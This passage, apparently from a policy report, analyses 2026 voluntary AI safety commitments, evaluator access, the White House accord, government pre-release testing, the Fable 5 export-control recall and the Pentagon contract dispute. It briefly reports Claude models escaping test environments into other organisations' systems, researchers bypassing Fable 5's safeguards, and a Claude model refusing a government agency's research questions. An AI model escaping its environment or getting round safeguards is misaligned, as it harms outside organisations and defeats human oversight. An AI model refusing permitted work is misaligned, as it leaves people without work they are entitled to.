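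This argument is sound in the prisoner's dilemma, where the party that keeps its promise while the others break theirs does worst. But the pledge was supposed to apply when stopping was hard, and a promise to hold back only with a comfortable lead applies when stopping is easiest. Anthropic also knew in 2023 that it had competitors. Its better argument is that it expected governments or rivals to adopt similar limits, and too few did.

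Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, raised a different objection. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold without the right safeguards would have served as a warning. He warned that without such a threshold, danger could grow gradually and no single moment would force a decision.

OpenAI set four conditions for lowering a safeguard. It must confirm that the risks have actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment will not meaningfully add to the overall danger, and remain more protective than the rival. The announcement is the most useful condition because outsiders learn from it when the promise has weakened. The comparison with the rival is less reassuring because it ties OpenAI's minimum to the least careful developer's conduct. If that developer removed all its protections, OpenAI could meet this condition with very modest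 ones.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, compared the two versions and noticed that OpenAI no longer generally required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. OpenAI did not include this in its list of changes.

The changes by Anthropic and OpenAI both count as unilateral loosening, even though the companies published the new texts. Neither company asked permission, and it is unclear whose permission they would have needed, because a pledge to the public has no obvious recipient who could release them from it. But people had relied on the pledges. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic for one of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. An engineer who joined because of the pledge to pause had good reason to feel misled in February 2026.

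A company's conduct may nevertheless change less than its promises. In a November post quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first long stage of training, for its next model. The delay was for six weeks or more, while Anthropic worked on the model's security and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Anthropic slowed down nine months after it had stopped promising to pause. The delay is real restraint, but a government could not have planned on it, because Anthropic decided its timing and length.

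### Anthropic lets evaluators in

Companies also strengthen their own pledges. In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately, whatever the others did. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day that OpenAI would match this.

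Anthropic wanted its competitors to follow its example but did not make its own promise conditional on their doing so. Amodei's account of recruitment suggests why this can work. If engineers and customers prefer a company with outside evaluators, rivals have to bring in evaluators too or lose those engineers and customers. He calls this a "race to the top" and admits that commercial pressure also pushes companies the other way.

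A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The terms differ considerably.

| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Company hardware, office space and internal tools, broadly as Anthropic's own risk staff have | Models, code, data and staff chosen for each assessment |
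| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Specific questions, such as misbehaviour in one large training run |
| Length | Continuing, according to the September pledge | Short pilots, for example four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce |
| Publication | No prior approval, with limited redactions | Differs by assessor. Apollo will publish two reports, from which OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |

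CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the METR team has six people and that Anthropic may redact information including customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. At OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a finding, Apollo may report the refusal.

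The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four assessments but concludes that they fall well short of what Altman promised. The evaluators cannot read the company's Slack messages, OpenAI limits whom they may talk to, and none of them is assigned to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed took the same view. Their dispute with the company is a reason for caution, but OpenAI partly supports their view by conceding, in a footnote to its announcement, that METR had proposed a broader assessment.

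OpenAI presented the agreements as its way of carrying out the White House accord of 29 September, and thezvi accepts that this is plausible. Whether OpenAI kept its word depends on which promise it is judged by, and a company that makes two overlapping promises can report its success against the weaker one. The accord requires only some independent assessment, so the agreements specify how OpenAI will meet it and may go further. But they unilaterally loosen the pledge Altman made 17 days earlier, unless fuller access follows.

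In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors fails on authority, because a bank cannot expel its supervisor, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access as freely as it granted it.

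METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate review of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, gives some idea of how redaction works in practice. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and which conclusions depended on them. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He also explained, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the review began before the pledge and is not part of it.

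Anthropic could therefore have kept its September promise despite the heavy redactions, but they show that when an evaluator has employee-like access, everyone else may have to rely on the evaluator's word. The same review also put Anthropic's development at about twice the speed of a year earlier. Anthropic let METR publish this while Anthropic's chief executive was calling for a slower pace, which counts in favour of the arrangement.

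### The accord of 29 September

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has six corporate signatories, far fewer than the 2023 or Seoul commitments. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump. According to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, although both companies had accepted the 2023 commitments.

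The accord begins with a general statement that every company training and deploying frontier models is responsible for having robust internal processes and controls. Each signatory then promises four layers:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
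2. An internal team with the power to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same thing from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which oversees the work, receives reports from the internal and external reviewers, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Infosecurity Magazine connects the clause about hacking with recent incidents that three of the signatories had disclosed. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had reported incidents of their own.

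The companies also agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and the accord states that it may make sense over time "to codify these steps into laws or regulations". As quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, it commits the companies to the controls and audits "regardless of whether this is required". The accord is therefore voluntary but not clearly interim. It names no end date and treats a law as a possibility, whereas in 2023 the companies promised to continue until regulation arrived.

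Unlike most of the 2023 commitments, the accord requires an outsider to examine a company's controls. However, the National Law Review notes that it sets no auditor qualifications, independence standard or testing method, and does not require companies to publish the results. It also does not specify what a board committee must do when an auditor finds something serious. A company could therefore comply by hiring a friendly consultant and keeping the report confidential.

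### The December dates

On 3 December officials from the administration's AI task force met the signatories and agreed on dates for parts of the accord. The table follows the White House statement that Reuters summarised in The Standard.

| Date | Undertaking | Already in the accord? | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team | Yes, without a date | Specification |
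| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, without a date | Specification |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls | The controls are, but not the announcement | Small added term |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Only as "robust" controls | Specification |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet and review compliance with the accord | The committee is, but not a review of the whole accord | A soft date, with a small added term |

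This is mostly a matter of how specific the promises are. A promise to hire an auditor with no deadline is almost impossible to break, because the company can say it is still looking. From January, companies can no longer use that excuse.

The minimum standards are harder to classify. They partly define "robust", but the minimum may be lower than that word suggested. The summary also leaves open whether the companies will share one standard or each write its own. If each writes its own, this part of the accord will resemble the Responsible Care codes, under which chemical companies set their own targets.

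Only the commitment on the board committee has the softer wording. The White House announced that each company "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January, so a company that tried and failed would not have broken its pledge. The softer wording is odd, because a company can call a meeting of its own directors more easily than it can find a suitable auditor. The committee is also the part of the accord that could most readily overrule a chief executive who wants to release a model.

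News reports disagree about whether the deadlines are binding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, says they are, while the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord itself nonbinding. The distinction matters little so far because, according to LaCasse, nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a deadline. The companies appear to have agreed to the added terms rather than had them imposed unilaterally, although the published account of what they accepted comes from the White House.

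None of the dates had passed by the first week of December. Anthropic and OpenAI had already engaged outside evaluators, so they may need to do little more to meet the auditor deadline. However, the December statement refers to hiring an auditor, while Anthropic holds that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they examine. Hiring an auditor would meet the deadline, but the auditor might be less independent than Anthropic thinks evaluators should be.

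### General principles and state laws

On 4 December, one day after the White House meeting, developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft endorsed the ten Dumfries House Principles in London. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that promotes relations with the United States, coordinated the drafting after King Charles III brought AI leaders together in Scotland in September. The principles require rigorous testing of capabilities that could cause grave or irreversible harm, and they require humans to remain responsible for decisions such as whether to kill, convict or refuse medical care.

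ABC Color's *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (2026) reports that the ten principles offer values and limits and do not try to prescribe a system of regulation. It is hard to see how anyone could show that a company had broken them. They may be most useful as a starting point for a later agreement. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants world leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*.

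Some American states have made parts of the older pledges compulsory. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. The Seoul promise to publish a framework is now law for the largest developers in California, including some that could otherwise have withdrawn theirs. It is less clear whether the 2023 commitments, which were to last until regulations covered the same issues, have expired as a result. The companies never settled whether a state law would count, or what should happen if a law covered only some of the eight commitments.

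Under California's law, developers also cannot loosen their policies quietly, because they must publish any materially changed framework within 30 days and explain the change. But the law leaves developers to decide most of how strict their frameworks are, and the state can then enforce what they write. This gives them a reason to promise less, as platforms had when the EU began to audit the commitments they had chosen under its disinformation code. Less than two months after the Californian law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. It gave competition as its reason, and the timing alone does not show that legal risk played any part.

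## Government testing of AI models before release

Officials who read a developer's published safety framework learn only what the company chose to include. Pre-deployment testing lets government specialists examine a model before customers get it. In both the United States and Britain, this testing depends on voluntary agreements, since neither country has a national law requiring developers to submit models. The American agreements came under strain in 2026, when officials asked developers for more than the agreements were known to cover and, in one case, forced a model off the market three days after its launch.

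### The agreements with CAISI

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first American agreements on government testing in August 2024, with what was then the US AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department. These were memoranda of understanding, which record what each side intends to do and are usually not enforceable in court. The institute would receive major new models from both companies before and after release, suggest safety improvements, and work with the companies on ways to evaluate and reduce risks.

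The institute grew out of President Biden's executive order on AI and survived the order's revocation. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its mission. It would focus on demonstrable dangers to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and would also assess foreign models and oppose foreign rules that burdened American companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the institute was expected to turn from AI safety to accelerating AI, but it kept testing models. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also outlasted the administration that negotiated them.

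On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI plan, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent agency, NIST. A spokesperson told Axios that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda, so both companies evidently agreed to the changes. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies took on added terms, because neither CAISI nor the developers have published the agreements.

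| Subject | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Access | CAISI can test models before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Which models a developer must offer, and how much of the system testers can inspect |
| Timing | Testing begins before a model is publicly available | How many days CAISI gets |
| Confidentiality | Tests can take place in classified settings, and other agencies' specialists can join them | Who receives the results, and what CAISI may publish |
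| Exit | Participation is voluntary | How much notice either side must give, and whether a developer can leave during a test |

Developers remove safeguards for testing because if a model refuses every dangerous request, testers learn how well the refusals work but not what the model could do for someone who got past them. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of still-unreleased advanced models.

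The testing can also benefit the companies. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

The gap about timing matters most for judging compliance. A developer that hands over a model two days before launch has given access before release, but testers can do far less in two days than in 30. If the agreements contain no minimum period, a developer could shorten the testing without violating its commitment. A deadline set later would clarify the original commitment rather than add to it only if the parties had already understood "before release" to mean roughly that long.

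### Testing in Britain

Britain's testing arrangements began at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where several leading developers agreed that governments should have a role in testing their models before release. They set no dates or procedures. In April 2024, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only large developer to have given Britain's AI Safety Institute anything close to early access.

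Cooperation then improved. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published their findings. In February 2025 the British body changed its name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and put more emphasis on crime and national security, but like CAISI, it kept testing through the change.

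Britain has been somewhat more open about its terms. It has published general, legally non-binding memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, but these do not set a number of days for testing a new model either.

UK AISI and CAISI therefore have similar formal powers, and neither can compel a developer to hand over a model. But the American government has far more power over the companies because it buys their products and can restrict their exports. British officials could make it harder for an American developer to operate in Britain, but they could not shut down its model worldwide.

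### Up to 30 days

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on AI innovation and security that gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was a "covered frontier model", give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose which trusted partners should get it early. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were covered, using a classified test of their hacking capabilities.

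Under the order, the 30 days come before release to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, though news reports often describe them as coming before public release. If those partners then had the model for a month, the public could wait two months. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered ten would still be within the order's terms.

The number was a compromise. The May 2026 draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The signed version also added the commerce secretary to the officials the designers had to consult. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency had the main responsibility. Developers thus had existing agreements with CAISI and the prospect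 of a separate arrangement with other parts of the government.

Two clauses became important within days. Section 3(c) rules out reading that part of the order as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Section 5, however, leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact and gives nobody a right to enforce the order against the government. Officials' promise not to use the framework as a licensing system therefore did not stop them from using other laws against a model they considered dangerous.

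### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against being used for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a method that broadly unlocked the model's hacking abilities.

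On 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive under export-control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The directive barred foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

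The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Accounts differ on what this allowed and how Anthropic reacted. Most of the government's account comes from unnamed sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, which also quotes a source close to Anthropic.

| Question | Officials' account | Anthropic's account |
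|---|---|---|
| How serious was the flaw? | It opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model | It gave access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do |
| How did Anthropic respond? | It brushed off the first warnings, and its chief executive could not be reached | Its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything |
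| Was there a fair chance to avoid the controls? | Yes, if the company had engaged more seriously | No, because the first call contained no details, only a request to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes |

Officials had good reasons to hurry if they believed the flaw was serious. The model was already public, so an attacker might exploit the flaw while they gathered evidence. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the administration feared misuse by military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere. An official also told Fox Business that the exchanges with Anthropic had damaged trust. If a company seems reluctant to fix one problem, a government may reasonably doubt that it will report the next one.

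Anthropic objected to the directive's evidence and to its standard for recalling a model. The directive gave no details of the danger, and by the evening of 12 June Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It argued that no developer can yet build safeguards that are impossible to get around, and that recalling a model for every narrow flaw would stop new releases across the industry. But in the same statement it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in a statute.

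Anthropic has offered more detailed evidence than the government on the technical question. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that all eight other models Anthropic tried could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability. It also says that CAISI researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the episode and agreed that they were extremely strong. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a great deal of money at stake, and the government may have relied on evidence it could not publish. Neither side has published anything that would settle who called whom and when.

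The accounts agree that officials wanted Fable 5 withdrawn and that Anthropic withdrew it only when it had to. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to pull the model voluntarily.

### Restored access and new undertakings

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming work.

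Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to three things. Sobhan lists them, citing a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic published its own, longer list on 30 June.

| Lutnick's letter | Anthropic's published undertakings |
|---|---|
| Detect and address security risks proactively | Investigate significant ways around its safeguards quickly, notify officials, and share new safeguards for independent testing |
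| Cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models | Give officials expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, with Anthropic staff to help the testers |
| Report malicious activity | Share reports on threats before publishing them, and join a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities |
| Not listed | Provide research teams and computing power for joint work, and help develop a voluntary standard for the industry |

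Anthropic describes its list as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. It already gave the government early access, for instance, but "expanded" access and a dedicated supply of computing power go further. Anthropic does not specify how many days officials will get. The list also has no end date, although Anthropic tied the increase in cooperation to the completion of an industry framework for judging weaknesses in safeguards.

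Anthropic had begun drafting that framework with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score each weakness by how much new capability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Officials and Anthropic had no agreed scale of this kind on 12 June, so they could look at the same demonstration and disagree about whether it called for a software update or a recall.

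Lutnick also warned in his letter that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments. Anthropic describes these commitments as voluntary cooperation, but breaking them could bring a severe penalty, and the letter leaves the department to decide whether Anthropic has broken them.

### Was it a unilateral tightening?

There is a strong case that the government used a separate legal power and left the voluntary arrangement alone. The directive rested on export-control law, which predated the June order and which the order expressly preserved. The order's framework did not yet exist on 12 June, because its designers had until 1 August to finish it. The directive did not change the access Anthropic owed CAISI. As far as outsiders know, the CAISI agreements gave the government access to models without promising developers that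 a tested model could stay on sale.

The government's conduct suggests the opposite. Several sources told Fox Business that officials had told Anthropic the launch would be the first test of the June order. The official who criticised the company's response cited expectations set before the launch. Officials also appear to have asked for the withdrawal first, then ordered something close to it later the same day. Finally, they lifted the controls in return for promises about future models, which the voluntary arrangement covers but a dispute over one flaw in Fable 5 would not.

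These descriptions are compatible. With the directive of 12 June, as with the imagined statute requiring 60 days, the government used a separate power to impose more than Anthropic had accepted. No published document contains a promise to leave tested models on the market, so the directive does not show that the government broke a promise. That conclusion would change if an unpublished agreement obliged officials to raise concerns through CAISI first.

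The undertakings of 30 June are a separate change. Anthropic consented to them, but under heavy pressure, because its most capable models were unavailable to most of its customers at the time. How troubling that is depends on whether the controls were justified. If Fable 5 was dangerous, lifting the controls in exchange for better safeguards was an ordinary way to settle a regulatory dispute. If the flaw was trivial, the bargain looks more like hold-up, because Anthropic had already launched the model and customers had come to rely on it.

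No court appears to have ruled on the directive before it ended. If Anthropic had sought compensation under a contract, the government could have argued that the directive was a sovereign act, although it targeted two models from one company and was far from a general law.

Anthropic would have had a weak argument for leaving its agreement with CAISI by claiming that the government had broken it. It had a much better reason to rely less on testing to prevent later trouble, because weeks of joint testing before the launch had not prevented a shutdown three days after it.

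### A limited launch for GPT-5.6

OpenAI faced a milder demand in the same month. After a government request, it released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of approved customers in the last full week of June, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*. The company delayed the full public launch. Sam Altman wrote that Friday, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal," Sobhan reports.

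The June order already included a stage in which trusted partners would have a model before everyone else, but it gave officials no say over when that stage should end. OpenAI accepted a condition that was not in the order, at least for one model, when it agreed to hold back the public launch.

The request came two weeks after the government had shut off Anthropic's models, so OpenAI could understand what might follow a refusal without being threatened. It may have agreed for reasons other than fear, such as wanting a cautious launch anyway or thinking the government's concerns were sound. But Altman's remark suggests that OpenAI would not have chosen this procedure on its own.

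### The unpublished framework

After the June episode, developers had an interest in clearer rules. At the start of July, Stan (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that the government was negotiating with developers over benchmarks, timelines, and who could have access to new models at home and abroad. Four weeks later, Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model, and whether participation was truly voluntary.

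The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. The White House planned to discuss it with companies that week but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The benchmarks and the thresholds for covered models are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but the White House kept it private, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

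The government has a reasonable argument for keeping the benchmarks secret. A detailed test of hacking skills could help attackers, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to score just below the threshold. Neither concern justifies withholding the rules on timing, confidentiality and withdrawal.

The secrecy also puts small developers at a disadvantage, because only their larger competitors have read the terms of the review. A small developer can ask officials whether its model is covered, but it cannot plan for the review without knowing those terms. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview, and that in September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish the framework.

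CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and Conner found the same in mid-October. It appears to have remained unpublished as of early December. The White House accord of 29 September relied more on auditors chosen by the companies. The accord did not cancel the framework, so the government can still offer the 30-day review.

The text of the August framework is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it only filled in details of the June order or added terms to it. For example, a clause letting officials extend the 30-day period would add a term, whereas one defining when the period begins would not. A company that accepted an extension clause might not be free to disclose it.

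### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

Anthropic was already in court with another part of the government when the export controls arrived. That dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not testing, but it is relevant here because one side wanted to change terms that both had been working under for some time. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the main facts.

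From March 2025, the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, used special versions of Claude under a more permissive policy than ordinary customers have. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic could neither see how the department used Claude nor enforce them technically. In July 2025, the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

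That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform. The department insisted that Anthropic remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the prohibitions on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put the "all lawful uses" wording into every contract for AI services.

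The department held that the military must decide how to fight within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Anthropic accepted that military decisions belong to the government, but argued that Claude was not reliable enough to select and kill targets by itself, and that existing law had not been written with AI surveillance in mind. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

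On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it did not, he said, the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The threats seem inconsistent, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

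The department made its designation in early March under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in California sided with Anthropic in a preliminary ruling on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other statute, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. The final rulings also differed.

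| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the statute covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the department acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful, with a permanent injunction | Designation upheld by two votes to one |

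The appeals court thought the department could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse to cooperate during an operation and that this would lead to deaths. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied partly on an earlier incident in which Claude had refused researchers' questions at a government agency. The US District Court for the Northern District of California had given the same kind of incident little weight, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked promptly to solve the problem. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, would have required a hostile motive under both statutes.

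The practical result favours the government, because the designation upheld in Washington remains in force despite Anthropic's victory in California (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that all its judges would probably hear the case.

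The department was entitled to ask for different terms, and even the Californian court accepted that it could choose another supplier. For a new platform, it could insist on any wording it wanted. The demand became a unilateral tightening when the department tried to remove limits it had already been working under and threatened penalties far beyond ending the contract. Neither court had to decide whether the department broke the July 2025 agreement. If it did, under the rule from *Winstar*, Anthropic could probably expect money at most, not a right to keep supplying Claude on the old terms.

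The appeals ruling makes contractual restrictions less secure for other suppliers. A company might agree on limits with the government, honor the agreement, and later be treated as a supply-chain risk for refusing to drop those limits. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling reaches almost every government contractor. That may be an exaggeration, since the judges were dealing with software that could refuse orders in combat. But a developer negotiating usage limits now has to consider the possible consequences of refusing a later change.

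### What developers did afterwards

None of the five developers with CAISI agreements is known to have withdrawn from testing. Anthropic had an updated agreement with CAISI in May, two months after the Pentagon designated it a risk. It also worked with the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies on the approach behind the June order while it was suing the Pentagon. After the export controls, it promised the government more access.

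It is harder to know whether companies have submitted every important model since August. CAISI does not announce each test when it happens, and the thresholds for the 30-day review are classified. Outsiders therefore cannot tell a developer that skipped the review from one whose model fell below the thresholds.

On 30 June Anthropic also called for strong regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers, and for a durable and transparent process for government involvement in releases. A statute would limit officials as well as developers, which is attractive to a company that has just had to withdraw its two newest models with very little warning. But Anthropic had pressed for regulation before June, so its support for binding rules did not begin with the withdrawal.

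The effect on disclosure may take longer to appear. The government learned of the weakness in Fable 5 from work by researchers at Amazon, which was helping to test the release. If a reported weakness can lead to a recall, developers have a reason to let fewer outsiders look for one. This incentive is similar to the ratchet effect. There is no public evidence that any developer has restricted outside testing for this reason.

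### Trust or dependence

A developer might keep submitting models because it trusts officials to use the access fairly, or because it depends on their goodwill. Its visible behaviour would be the same either way. Officials spoke of damaged trust with Anthropic in June, yet formal cooperation increased by the end of the month. That suggests dependence played a part, but Anthropic also believes outside testing makes its models safer and might have offered more access for that reason alone.

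Bove lists several reasons for Anthropic to stay on good terms with the administration. The company relies heavily on federal contracts and was preparing to go public after investors valued it at $965 billion in May. Buyers of its shares would worry that the government could switch off its best models. The new agreements of May 2026 have a similar problem, because CAISI announced them one day after reports that the administration was considering preclearance of new models. The companies had presumably begun negotiating before those reports, but they may already have expected compulsory rules if they refused.

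Events in June changed trust and dependence at the same time. The export controls gave developers a reason to think officials might act without showing their evidence, and also showed how much a dispute could hurt them. There are only five companies, all exposed to the same government, so no comparable group experienced one change without the other.

UK AISI has much less power than the American government to punish an American developer, so continued cooperation with UK AISI is better evidence that the developer is willing to be tested. The evidence is still imperfect, because the British and American institutes work closely together and a company that stopped helping one might offend the other. Developers also want to sell to the British government.

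A resentful developer could stay in the arrangement but do less, as many participants in the laboratory experiments did, so the quality of cooperation would be a better measure than the number of models submitted. CAISI could compare how early and how fully each company cooperated before and after 12 June, but it has not published the figures.

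## Clauses and procedures that keep an interim commitment alive

When American officials took action against Anthropic in June 2026, the two sides had no agreed scale for judging a flaw in a model's safeguards and no published procedure for changing their obligations to each other. Negotiators of arms, trade and environmental agreements have long faced similar gaps and have written clauses to fill them.

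### Fixing the starting position

A party can gain leverage during talks on a final agreement by building or demanding more. A standstill clause prevents this by holding every party to its position on a stated date. Under the Interim Agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to start building more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July. They did not have to agree on a fair balance first.

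A standstill limits only what it covers. The 1972 freeze covered launchers, and over the next few years both countries enlarged their arsenals without violating it by fitting many of their missiles with several warheads each. AI capabilities could outgrow a baseline even faster. If the developer and the government in the earlier example fix access at 30 days, a year later testers may have the same 30 days to examine a far more capable model. A standstill on access therefore needs a review date and a statement of what testers should be able to finish in that time.

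### Adjusting old obligations and adding new ones

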